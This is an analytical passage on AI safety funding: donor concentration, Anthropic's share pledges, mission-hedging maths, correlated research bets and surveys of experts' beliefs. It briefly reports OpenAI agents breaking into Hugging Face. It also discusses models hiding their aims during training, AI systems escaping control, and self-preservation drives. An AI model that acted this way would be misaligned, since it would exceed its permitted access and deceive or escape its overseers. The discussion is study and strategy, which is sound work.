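Lightcone Commons has so far reorganised more existing funding than it has added. Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for about $15 million of the $24 million on its first list of donors. Another $4 million came from two existing AI safety funds, one of which was closing and spending its remaining money. About $5 million came from two anonymous donors who may be new to the field. The first round has since grown to around $45 million, but the platform no longer publishes most donors' contributions, so outsiders cannot tell how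 much of the increase is new money. The platform could still attract independent donors later, since they can give through it without building a foundation.

BlueDot has taken over a Coefficient Giving programme that helps people move into AI safety careers, and Coefficient Giving is supporting it with a grant. BlueDot now makes the decisions, but this doesn't add a source of money.

Matching schemes are harder to judge. The Survival and Flourishing Fund promises to match outside donations to some grantees, for instance with two dollars for every one, partly to diversify their funding. A match adds money only if the outside donor would otherwise have given less. A reader of Habryka's announcement pointed out that matches can become strange when funds share donors, because Coefficient Giving's money could count as the outside donation that unlocks more of Moskovitz's.

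Government money does not depend on any philanthropist's fortune, but governments often combine it with private donations. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million run by the UK's AI Security Institute, also has money from Schmidt Sciences, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, among others. Nobody has published how much each contributed, so the government's share is unknown. In the United States, a joint programme of two federal agencies offers university researchers about $1.5 million each for a year's work on making AI more reliable and controllable. Such public money suits academic research much better than political advocacy or criticism of the government's own policies.

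Astralis, Beckers and Schmidt Sciences together account for about $130 million, or 7%, of the money expected in 2026. Adding Longview's donors brings this to $330 million, or 18%. The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, with an expected $250 million. It is independent of Moskovitz, but its wealth depends on the share price of OpenAI, whose products AI safety researchers are trying to make safe.

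## Safety money held as shares in AI companies

In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, which raised about $94 billion for the company and valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic, its founders and its staff have promised to give away many of the shares they still own. If even a few per cent of those donations go to AI safety, much of the field's funding will depend on one company's share price.

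### What Anthropic and its staff have promised

Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each owns about 240 million shares, so the pledge covers about 1.34 billion shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Less than a month before the flotation, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the same pledge at the price of Anthropic's last private share sale. The pledge's value rose by about 40% although the founders had not promised any more shares.

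*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes two further commitments. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company that it owns. It also matches its employees' gifts, and about half of the staff take part. For each share pledged, Anthropic adds three for longer-serving employees and one for newer ones, so a $1 million pledge at the higher rate sends $4 million to charity. Anthropic pays the match in its own shares, so a fall in the share price reduces the value of both the gift and the match.

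The table shows the value of these promises at the lowest price since the flotation, at the offer price, and at the closing price on 30 November. The figures for employees are estimates by the news site TechCrunch, as reported by Canelakes.

| Promise | Shares (millions) | At $73.85 | At $83 | At $106.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | 1,340 | $99 billion | $112 billion | $143 billion |
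| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | $63 billion | $70 billion | $90 billion |
| Employees' pledges | 240 | $18 billion | $20 billion | $26 billion |
| Anthropic's match | 560 | $41 billion | $46 billion | $59 billion |
| Total | 2,990 | $221 billion | $248 billion | $318 billion |

A $1 change in the share price changes the total by about $3 billion, which is more than all AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, fell as low as $73.85 the following week, and closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) reported a new record on 3 December, and a day later Fortune put the price about 45% above the offer price.

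The Public Benefit Fund could grow faster than Anthropic's share price, because the board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50%. If the board counts from the offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the first addition would come at $124.50 a share. The fund would then own 7% of the company instead of 5%, and the fund's value would have more than doubled after a 50% rise in the share price.

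Shareholders can sell or give away very little of this stock yet. Lock-up agreements stop existing shareholders from selling for a set period after a flotation. For most of Anthropic's shareholders, that period lasts up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, though it could end sooner if the company publishes its first-quarter results before then. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that many employees cannot even give away most of their shares until spring. The founders must wait up to a year, but they can sell some shares at about the same time as the staff.

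Donations may take even longer to reach charities. Many employees are likely to use donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them recommend grants later. These funds have no minimum annual payout.

### How much could reach AI safety

Nobody has announced what share of this money will go to AI safety. The founders have not chosen recipients, and Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

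The Public Benefit Fund may give AI safety very little. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company will keep its safety research in-house because that work also has commercial value. It suggests the fund could make large donations to traditional charities, pay particular groups of people directly, or help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, which excludes part of AI safety's policy work.

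Anthropic's recent gifts suggest similar priorities. Canelakes lists $200 million for research on AI and jobs, $150 million for a scheme that places early-career workers in charities, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. Anthropic also gave $40 million, 9% of the total, to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. This is political spending, which the fund cannot do. The founders and staff may give their own money differently, since many of them joined Anthropic because they worried about AI risk.

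If 1% of the $248 billion goes to AI safety over ten years, the field will receive about $250 million a year, while 10% would bring about $2.5 billion, more than all its funders together expect to give in 2026. The difference between these guesses is far larger than the effect of any share price change since the flotation, so AI safety organisations have at least as much reason to worry about the new donors' priorities as about the stock market.

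### AI shares behind the existing funders

The OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of OpenAI when the company restructured in October 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion. OpenAI has since issued more shares, so the percentage is probably lower now. According to Manifund, AI resilience is one of the foundation's three priorities, and it includes AI model safety as well as biological threats, cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people.

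Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million in 2026, about 0.2% of what its stake in OpenAI was worth in 2025. Even if the stake lost 80% of that value, it would still be worth about a hundred times the expected giving for 2026. A crash would hurt the foundation's grantees only if the foundation decided to cut its budget or could not find buyers for its shares.

Tallinn led an early $124 million funding round for Anthropic in 2021, in which Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) also bought shares. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences are therefore all linked to the same investment. These four funders account for about 64% of the AI safety money expected in 2026, or 77% with the OpenAI Foundation included.

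Those percentages overstate how much the field depends on Anthropic, because the investors had other wealth and some may have sold their shares. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The shares can still pay for charitable work, so the move may not have reduced the pool's exposure. Much of Moskovitz's remaining fortune came from Meta, which also develops AI.

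### What became of FTX's Anthropic shares

FTX and Alameda paid about $500 million for roughly 8% of Anthropic before they failed. The stake was one of their best investments, but it passed to the bankruptcy estate. The estate sold about two thirds of the shares in March 2024 for $884 million and the rest later that year for about $450 million. The money went towards repaying customers and other creditors, and none of it went to AI safety.

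If later share issues had halved the stake, to 4% of Anthropic, it would have been worth about $60 billion at the 2026 offer price, some 45 times what the estate received. The estate was still right to sell, because its creditors had lost their savings, were waiting for repayment, and had not agreed to bet on an AI company. A donor's shares are available to the pool only after she has paid her debts.

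### Mission hedging

Mission hedging means holding assets that pay most in the situations where money would help one's cause most. A donor who funds work on climate change might buy shares in an oil company. If the world burns more oil than she expects, the damage will be worse and she will have more money to spend on reducing it. Similarly, an AI safety donor could hold shares in AI companies, which may pay most if AI advances quickly and the danger grows.

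A donor can accidentally own assets that collapse just when her cause needs money. Suppose an AI system causes a disaster and governments respond by restricting the industry. AI shares might lose most of their value in the same month that those governments ask safety researchers for help.

Under the covariance rule, the value of a bet depends on how it moves with other donors' money. Under mission hedging, the value of a dollar can also change even if the size of the pool does not. Suppose, for example, that AI shares have an equal chance of doubling or falling by 80%, while cash keeps its value. The shares then return 10% on average. A fall of 80% is plausible, since Asana lost about that much in 2022 and Coinbase lost more.

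Suppose also that returns to spending are logarithmic, and that for a pool of a given size, an extra dollar does k times as much good in the boom as in the crash. If the pool has a fraction x of its money in AI shares, each dollar becomes 1 + x in the boom and 1 − 0.8x in the crash. The best x gives the highest value of

k × ln(1 + x) + ln(1 − 0.8x).

At that point, one more dollar of shares would add as much good in the boom as it would remove in the crash:

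k / (1 + x) = 0.8 / (1 − 0.8x).

Solving for x gives

x = (k − 0.8) / (0.8 × (1 + k)).

The table shows the best holding for several values of k. The last column repeats the calculation for a relative risk aversion of 2. A negative percentage means betting against AI shares.

| Usefulness of money in the boom, relative to the crash (k) | Best share of the pool in AI shares | Best share if relative risk aversion is 2 |
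|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −25% | −13% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 6% |
| 2 | 50% | 26% |
| 3 | 69% | 37% |
| 8 | 100% | 61% |

If money is equally useful in a boom and a crash, a $1 billion pool should hold $125 million in AI shares. It will then end with $1.125 billion in the boom or $900 million in the crash. If money is three times as useful in the boom, the pool should hold about $690 million in AI shares and end with $1.69 billion or $450 million. Losing more than half of the money in the crash is acceptable in this case because each dollar does only a third as much good there.

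These percentages apply to the whole pool, including future donations. Suppose the AI safety movement can count on $10 billion from donors who own no AI shares, and expects another $10 billion in gifts of AI shares. Half of the pool is then in AI shares before any other member buys one. If k is 1, members should reduce that exposure. If k is 3, they could buy another $3.75 billion of AI shares.

A donor whose shares are locked up cannot choose the best fraction to hold. In this example, a pool entirely in AI shares does more good than one entirely in cash only if money is more than 2.3 times as useful in the boom.

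### Is money more useful in an AI boom?

Nobody has measured k, but there are reasons to think it is above 1. If AI shares double because AI systems are improving faster than investors expected, there is less time to make those systems safe. Better systems can also do more of the safety research, so a safety group can get results by buying computing power instead of waiting to hire people.

A boom also makes safety work more expensive. AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares, so safety organisations have to offer higher salaries to compete when share prices rise. If the cost of safety research rises by half, a dollar buys a third less of it. That lowers k from 3 to 2, and the best holding in the example from 69% to 50%.

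The cause of a crash also matters. If AI shares fall because the technology disappoints, the danger is probably further away and safety work can wait. But shares might also fall after an accident, or because cheaper rivals take the leading companies' customers while AI itself keeps improving. Suppose money is three times as useful in a boom as after a disappointment, but a third of crashes have one of these other causes and leave money as useful as in the boom. On average, money is then only 1.8 times as useful in a boom as in a crash, and the best holding is about 45%.

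Shares in one company are a particularly unreliable hedge, because a safety fund needs money when AI as a whole advances, whichever company is ahead. On 23 November, for example, the Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies, rose by about 6% while Anthropic fell by 1.4%, although one day's trading proves little. A mix of AI developers, chipmakers and data-centre companies would follow the industry more closely, but it would also fall further than the general stock market if investors lost faith in AI.

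A hedge works only if the donor can sell the shares and spend the money in time. If AI became dangerous in early 2027, Anthropic's employees would be rich on paper but could give away little until their lock-ups ended. Safety groups would then need months to hire people, and money is less useful in the middle of a crisis than it would have been a year earlier.

When k is this uncertain, a moderate holding is safer than either extreme. Suppose k in the example is either 1 or 3. Holding 69% when k is 1 is as harmful as losing about 13% of the pool, and holding 12.5% when k is 3 is as harmful as losing about 12%. Holding 40% is as harmful as losing 3% to 4% in either case.

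### Shares and independent judgement

AI shares can also affect the decisions of people who scrutinise AI companies. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to investigate. Redwood's main funder is Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) uses this case to argue that independent scrutiny of AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", because much of the next wave of safety funding depends on the value of Anthropic and OpenAI. This exaggerates Redwood's present position, since its grants do not come mainly from OpenAI shares. The description would fit an evaluator that relied on gifts from the staff of the company it was evaluating.

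Suppose such an evaluator owns $20 million of Anthropic shares and discovers a dangerous flaw in one of Anthropic's models. If publishing the discovery lowers the share price by 5%, the evaluator loses $1 million. If Anthropic's employees also give it $10 million a year, and half of them stop in protest, it loses another $5 million a year. Selling the shares would prevent only the smaller loss. To protect itself from the larger one, the evaluator needs donors who have no connection with Anthropic.

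The bias can also work against a company's competitors. An evaluator with shares in Anthropic might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. Even if the evaluator ignored its financial interest, OpenAI could cite it to dismiss an accurate report.

Coefficient Giving adopted a policy on 22 October 2026 to avoid this problem in its own investments. Some important safety work takes place in for-profit companies, which it can support by buying shares. By default, it will give any shares it receives from AI and biosecurity companies directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will then have a financial interest in those companies, which should make Coefficient Giving's work on AI policy more credible. Manifund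 reports that Coefficient Giving expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars this way before the end of 2027, though grants will remain its main form of support.

The recipient is a sensible choice, because a malaria charity does not evaluate AI companies or advise governments on how to regulate them. But the policy also means that successful investments bring no money back to AI safety. If Coefficient Giving invests $300 million and the shares triple, the $900 million goes to the malaria charity. For someone who cares only about AI risk, the investment is effectively a grant and provides no mission hedge.

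Coefficient Giving still has a slight indirect interest in the value of the donated shares. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving would add $2 billion for malaria work over those two years. If the shares became very valuable, it might later decide that malaria needed less of its own money. But the shares would probably add to other donations instead of replacing them, because the Against Malaria Foundation estimates that it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years.

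The policy covers new investments by Coefficient Giving, but not its donors' personal fortunes or any shares its grantees own. Astralis refuses all money from AI companies and their employees, but most AI safety organisations could not do the same without giving up a large part of the expected funding. They could at least sell donated shares immediately, publish what they own, and keep staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

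### Selling early or holding on

The amounts already promised are a strong reason to sell. AI safety's future funding may depend heavily on AI companies even if nobody in the movement buys another share, and most of the founders' and employees' shares are in one company, Anthropic. Unless money is much more useful in a boom, people who plan to give Anthropic shares to AI safety should sell a large part of them as soon as they can, and other donors have little reason to buy more.

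Donors who sell can also spend before other money arrives, when the best opportunities are cheaper to fund. Reid gives this as one reason for Coefficient Giving's faster spending on global health. In AI safety, the advantage depends on whether the expected money arrives, and a crash in AI shares is one of the most likely reasons it might not.

An American who sells shares that have risen in value usually owes tax on the gain, but she avoids the tax if she donates the shares instead. The charity or donor-advised fund that receives them can sell them without paying the tax, so it has no tax reason to keep them.

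The case for holding the shares depends on mission hedging or on a belief that investors still undervalue AI. The FTX estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, and the rise in the company's value since then shows how expensive an early sale can be. But people remember this example because Anthropic did so well, and a donor at the time could not have known which AI company would. A donor who sold half of her Anthropic shares then would still have kept half of the later gains.

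Founders may have a better reason to wait before selling, because their votes can influence how a company weighs safety against profit. Anthropic's founders will have to sell gradually in any case, because they have pledged more shares than the company sold in its flotation, and selling them all at once would drive the price down.

A charity that receives AI shares should first sell enough to pay for the work it has already promised. Suppose it has $100 million in shares and has committed $60 million to salaries and grants over three years. If it keeps all the shares and they fall by 80%, it can pay for only a third of those commitments. If it sells $60 million, it can meet every commitment, and the remaining $40 million will become $80 million if the shares double or $8 million if they fall by 80%.

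## Shared beliefs and correlated bets on how AI turns out

Most people in the AI safety movement commit several years at a time to one problem and one way of tackling it, so they can't diversify the way a charity can by selling half of its AI shares. The movement can therefore diversify its work only if its members choose different research methods and political strategies, and if those choices don't all depend on the same belief about AI.

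### Choosing careers as a group

80,000 Hours recommends a "portfolio approach" to careers. Under this approach, a member of a community lists the best opportunities open to all its members, works out how they would ideally divide themselves among them, and takes the job that brings the community closest to that division. A person choosing by herself would instead look for the best job while treating everyone else's choices as fixed.

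Her choice then depends on how her strengths compare with other members'. Suppose a good software engineer, who is only average at running an office, could either earn money to donate or manage a charity's operations. If the other candidate for the operations job could earn even more in finance, the engineer should take the operations job so that he can earn and donate instead. By the same reasoning, if few people in AI safety know any law, a lawyer may do most good by working on regulation, even if she thinks technical research is more important.

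Members should also explore more than they would if they were working alone. 80,000 Hours' earlier article *The value of coordination* recommends taking some jobs to learn about them and tell others. Suppose an untested line of research has a 10% chance of being twice as valuable as the movement's usual work and a 90% chance of being worthless. A researcher who tries it for a year gives up, on average, 80% of a normal year's output. If only she acts on what she learns, she needs another eight years, on average, to make up the loss. But if a hundred colleagues would follow her into a successful new field, the movement gains an average of ten researcher-years of output in the first year after her trial.

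As a rough rule, 80,000 Hours suggests that a community devote 5% to 30% of its resources to exploration. For a community of 3,000 people, that means 150 to 900 full-time explorers, and 80,000 Hours guesses that effective altruism has fewer. Even if everyone agreed on priorities, the organization would put only about 40% of people in the most effective area and 23% in the next one or two. It would put another 15% in neglected areas that might later prove best, 12% in research into priorities, and 10% in areas where success is likely. It warns that any of these figures could easily be wrong by ten percentage points or more.

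Spreading out like this reduces risk only if the different kinds of work can fail separately. A researcher, a lobbyist and a doctoral student have different jobs, but all three may be counting on powerful AI arriving after 2030. If it arrives in 2028, the student has not finished her doctorate, the lobbyist's law is not yet in force, and no company has had time to use the researcher's results.

### Ten approaches to one problem

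Suppose ten teams each try a different way of making powerful AI safe, and each has a 10% chance of success. One success is enough, because every AI company could then use the method. If the approaches are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Now suppose that all ten approaches depend on the same assumption, which is 50% likely to be true. Each has a 20% chance of success if the assumption is true and none if it is false, so each still has a 10% chance overall. If the assumption is true, the probability that at least one approach succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Since the assumption has only a 50% chance of being true, the overall probability of at least one success is 45%. The correlation between any two approaches is only about 0.11, too small for the teams to notice by comparing their projects.

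| Number of approaches | All independent | All need the same assumption | Half need it, half need the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 18% | 20% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 67% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 89% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 50% | Over 99.9% |

Extra teams hardly help if they all share the assumption. Going from ten teams to a hundred raises the chance of success by only five percentage points, and no number of teams can raise it above 50%, just as correlation sets a minimum risk for a large group of investors. Ten teams do best if five bet on the assumption and five against it, because five then have a real chance of success whether or not the assumption is true.

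A group that needs only one success should want its members to take long shots, as long as those long shots are unrelated. Suppose the ten teams could instead all work on versions of one familiar method, which has a 40% chance of success but works for all of them or for none. Each team would be four times as likely to succeed as with a 10% long shot, but the group's chance would drop from 65% to 40%. Even five unrelated long shots would give the group a 41% chance.

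Members who each pick the approach most likely to succeed will not produce that variety. Suppose the assumption is 70% likely to be true, an approach that relies on it has a 14% chance of success, and one that relies on its being false has a 6% chance. If all ten teams choose the 14% approaches, the group succeeds 62% of the time. If three of them switch to the 6% approaches, the group succeeds 70% of the time, even though each of those three teams is less than half as likely to succeed as before.

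Variety is harmful if every part has to work. Suppose ten companies each have a 90% chance of keeping a dangerous AI system under control, and one escape would cause a disaster. The chance that all ten succeed is about 35% if their safeguards fail independently, but 90% if the safeguards always hold or fail together. A movement might therefore want many different research programmes but one well-tested standard for guarding the most dangerous systems.

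### Safety techniques with the same weaknesses

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines the extent to which existing proposals for making AI safe could fail together. AI companies increasingly rely on several layers of protection, so that a catastrophe happens only if every layer fails. If ten layers each have an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. But if there is even a 1% chance of some condition that defeats every layer, the chance that all ten fail rises to about 1%, roughly a hundred million times higher.

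Dung and Mai judged seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a system that hides its real aims during training. Three of the cheapest techniques train a model on human ratings, on ratings by another AI, or on the answers of a weaker model. These three share five of the seven weaknesses, so a company that uses all of them is less well protected than it may think. By contrast, debate (two AI systems argue before a human judge) and representation engineering (researchers adjust a model's internal activity) share only one weakness. Both could fail if a model learns to behave well in training but not in new situations.

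Based on these results, Dung and Mai recommend that research money should often go to techniques that fail in unusual ways, even if those techniques fail more often. Their ratings are judgements, which they call exploratory, and are not always consistent. For example, in their table they rate a method that breaks hard tasks into easier ones as safe from deceptive AI, but in the text they warn that deception could defeat it.

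A successful technique also helps only if companies use it. The technique with the fewest clear weaknesses in Dung and Mai's table is building AI systems that answer questions without pursuing goals of their own. Its main weakness is that these systems would probably be less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future, so companies might refuse to adopt them.

### What members believe about AI

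In a February 2026 survey about the future of AI, attendees at a meeting for leading thinkers on existential risk estimated when AI would be able to do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication.

| Estimate | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which such AI is 50% likely | 2033 | 2031 to 2036 | 2027 to 2045 |
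| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14% to 50% | 5% to 95% |

These leaders roughly agreed on when powerful AI would arrive but not on how dangerous it would be. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, the middle half of estimates for full automation ranged from about 2045 to after 2120, a much wider spread than among the leaders. Full automation is a more demanding milestone, and AI has advanced quickly since the survey, but the difference still suggests that people in AI safety agree more about timing than AI researchers in general do.

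People who expected powerful AI by 2032 tended to want more work on AI systems that seize power for themselves, while people who expected it later tended to want less. The 59 agreed more broadly about the danger of people using AI to seize power, and 43 of them wanted the movement to work on it more.

The survey may overstate how much the field agrees. One researcher complained that the organisers had mostly invited people with similar views, and guessed that these views represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. He added that the organisers had recommended memos urging more work on power-seeking by humans. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos.

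Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared safety researchers with other AI experts. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and 111 replied. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
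|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and the averages do not show how closely those ten agreed. Field's more useful finding is that beliefs were correlated across the whole sample. People who thought AI would remain a tool without goals also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that people could simply switch it off. A movement that recruits people because they share one of these beliefs is therefore likely to get people who share several.

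Older evidence shows more disagreement within the field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But researchers who disagree can still work on similar projects. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers generally thought current projects left large gaps in the range of plausible approaches. They were also good at predicting which approaches their colleagues favoured. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked researchers to rate 105 areas of work on AI reliability and security, warned that newcomers and funders may follow the most visible laboratories and crowd out better but less famous work.

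Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports on a 2024 survey of the broader effective altruism community, which about 1,850 people answered. About 70% rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health. Ratings for AI risk were higher among the people most involved in effective altruism and those who endorsed risk neutrality, and lower among those who deferred to mainstream experts. The members most willing to gamble may therefore be gathering in the same field, which would weaken the protection a group gets from having both bold and cautious people.

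### Opinions that come from the same few people

People who agree about AI may have reached the same conclusion separately or copied it from one another. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few people who gave dates for powerful AI had formed their own views. If these people all relied on the same ten or so thinkers but treated one another's estimates as independent, they would become too confident.

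Suppose a hundred people estimate when powerful AI will arrive, and each estimate is typically wrong by ten years. If they all work independently, their average is typically wrong by only one year. If fifty of them copy the same forecaster, that forecaster's opinion makes up half of the average. The effective number of opinions, calculated like the effective number of funders, is then about four (1 / (0.5² + 50 × 0.01²)), and the average is typically wrong by five years. Someone who doesn't know about the copying will think the group is five times as accurate as it is.

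In October 2022, 91 readers of two online forums named the people whose views on AI timelines they relied on most. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each named at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The survey's organisers thought that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky held closely related views, so relying on all three would provide less variety than it seems.

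The respondents were volunteers, and some may have claimed to think for themselves because their peers admire it. Still, the number of "myself" answers suggests that Clarke's ten thinkers were not the only influence on respondents' views. The survey is also four years old, and people now have much more direct experience of capable AI to judge from.

Opinions about AI companies can spread in the same way. 80,000 Hours describes how a rumour about a person grows when somebody hears it from two people and counts it twice, although one heard it from the other. Suppose members of the movement persuade one another like this that a particular company will always put safety before profit. Some take jobs there, some share their research with it, and others plan political campaigns around its support. If competition later makes the company abandon its promises, all of that work loses much of its value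 at once. 80,000 Hours recommends asking people for the reasons for their impressions, which makes it easier to notice when two opinions have the same source.

### Dividing money among rival outlooks

Funders can protect themselves against shared mistakes by supporting people who disagree. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes how the funder divides its money among four outlooks, which emphasise measurable improvements in human health and wellbeing, preventing global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people. When it was called Open Philanthropy, the funder described this policy as putting significant resources behind every outlook it found highly plausible, not just its best guess.

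This policy does little to diversify bets within AI safety, because the field falls under a single outlook, the one concerned with catastrophes. To diversify, a funder who cares only about AI risk needs to support groups within the field that disagree, such as some that expect powerful AI in 2028 and others that expect it in 2040. Coefficient Giving has said that transformative AI may arrive soon, and because it is the field's main funder, its view on timing affects many organisations' plans at once.

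The other funders vary somewhat, although they share some blind spots. According to Manifund, Tallinn's priorities include restricting AI through liability laws, speed limits and off-switches, while Macroscopic concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. A discovery that made one of these programmes pointless might leave the other useful.

One objection is that people who have found the truth should agree, and should not pay others to do work based on a mistaken view. Coefficient Giving partly agrees, since an investor who knew which share would do best would buy only that share. But it replies that its outlooks rest on different values, which evidence cannot settle, and that each outlook has a limited number of excellent opportunities. It also wants to be able to change direction quickly if its views change.

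The reply about values is weaker within AI safety, where many disagreements concern facts such as when powerful AI will arrive. But agreement about facts is strong evidence only if people reached it independently. Suppose ten people, each right 70% of the time, give the same answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. If they worked independently, their answer is about 99.98% likely to be right. If nine of them copied the tenth, it is only 70% likely to be right.

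Even members who agree about the probabilities may do best by dividing their work. In the research-team example, if everyone is 90% sure of the shared assumption and there are only ten teams, all of them should rely on it. If there are twenty teams, five should prepare for it being false, which raises the chance of at least one success from 89% to 94%. The case for funding unpopular approaches therefore gets stronger as the movement grows.

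The timing of powerful AI is one example. Kokotajlo is known for expecting it early, but one of his forecasts implies a 28% chance that it arrives during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later still. If the whole movement prepared for the next term because it is the most likely, it would have a 65% chance of being wrong. A footnote to *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* recommends that different groups do serious work on different assumptions. Some could study current AI systems, while others train students or build new research fields, which may take five or ten years to produce results.

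Some researchers respond that most people should still prepare for AI to arrive early, because fewer people would have worked on safety by then, the danger may be greater, and much of the work would still be useful if AI arrived later. If they are right about the last point, preparing for 2028 is a less concentrated bet than it seems. But it cannot replace slower projects, which need to start years before anyone knows whether there will be time to finish them.

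Dividing a movement also has drawbacks. People tend to work harder on ideas they believe in, so a funder would do better to find a sincere dissenter than to assign somebody to the unpopular side. Rival political strategies can also partly undo each other, as they might if one group campaigned to stop the development of more powerful AI while another helped a trusted company stay ahead of its competitors. Variety is more useful in research, where one team's failed experiment rarely prevents another team from succeeding.

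### One outcome for everyone

A varied movement is less likely to fail, but its members cannot spread the consequences of failure among themselves. An insurer that covers 10,000 houses can expect a few to burn down each year and use the premiums from the rest to pay for them. But if there is a 25% chance that AI causes a catastrophe, there is a 25% chance that every member of the movement suffers it, leaving nobody unaffected to make up the losses.

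Some of this risk would remain even if the movement supported every promising idea. Suppose there is a 20% chance that nobody can find a way to control powerful AI before it arrives. A thousand independent research programmes could make success very likely in the other 80% of cases, but could not reduce the overall chance of failure below 20%. To do that, members would have to change the situation, for instance by persuading governments to slow AI development.

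A risk-neutral person should still support whatever most reduces the chance of catastrophe, so bold research can still be the right choice. When a donor's startup fails, other donors can still fund the work she hoped to support, but if the movement as a whole fails to prevent a catastrophe, no other group's success makes up for it. In the biologists' example of travellers who choose between cars and planes, some carriers of a gene survive a plane crash because they drove that day. An AI catastrophe would affect every member of the AI safety movement, however much they disagree about AI.

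## How one member's failed bet costs the others their reputation and money

FTX's collapse also harmed people who hadn't made the bet. Its bankrupt estate demanded money back from charities that had done nothing wrong, and four years later critics still cited FTX's founder as a reason to distrust people who had never worked with him. The portfolio argument leaves out this kind of harm because it assumes that a member who loses a bet loses only her own stake.

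### When the harm outweighs the expected gain

Suppose a donor stakes $10 million at even money with a 60% chance of winning. Her expected gain is $2 million. Now suppose that if she loses, other members also lose L million dollars, because they have to repay old grants or because donors stop trusting them. The bet helps the pool only if

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × (10 + L) > 0,

which means that L must be below 5. In a pool of $2 billion, a loss of $5 million is only 0.25%. The table repeats the calculation for other chances of winning.

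| Chance of winning | Expected gain on a $10 million stake | Loss to other members that cancels it | Share of a $2 billion pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $0.2 million | $0.4 million | 0.02% |
| 55% | $1 million | $2.2 million | 0.11% |
| 60% | $2 million | $5 million | 0.25% |
| 75% | $5 million | $20 million | 1% |
| 90% | $8 million | $80 million | 4% |

Most failures don't hurt other members. If only one in a hundred does, the 60% bet is still worth taking unless that failure would cost them more than $500 million. (The limit is about $440 million at a relative risk aversion of 1, because losing a large part of the pool makes each remaining dollar more valuable.) So a member needs to know how her project would fail as well as how likely it is to fail.

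Making the stake smaller can make the financial risk to the pool negligible, but it may not reduce the harm to other members. If the donor stakes $1 million instead of $10 million, her expected gain falls to $200,000, but a scandal could be just as damaging. If every failure cost other members $5 million, their average cost per bet would be $2 million, ten times her expected gain.

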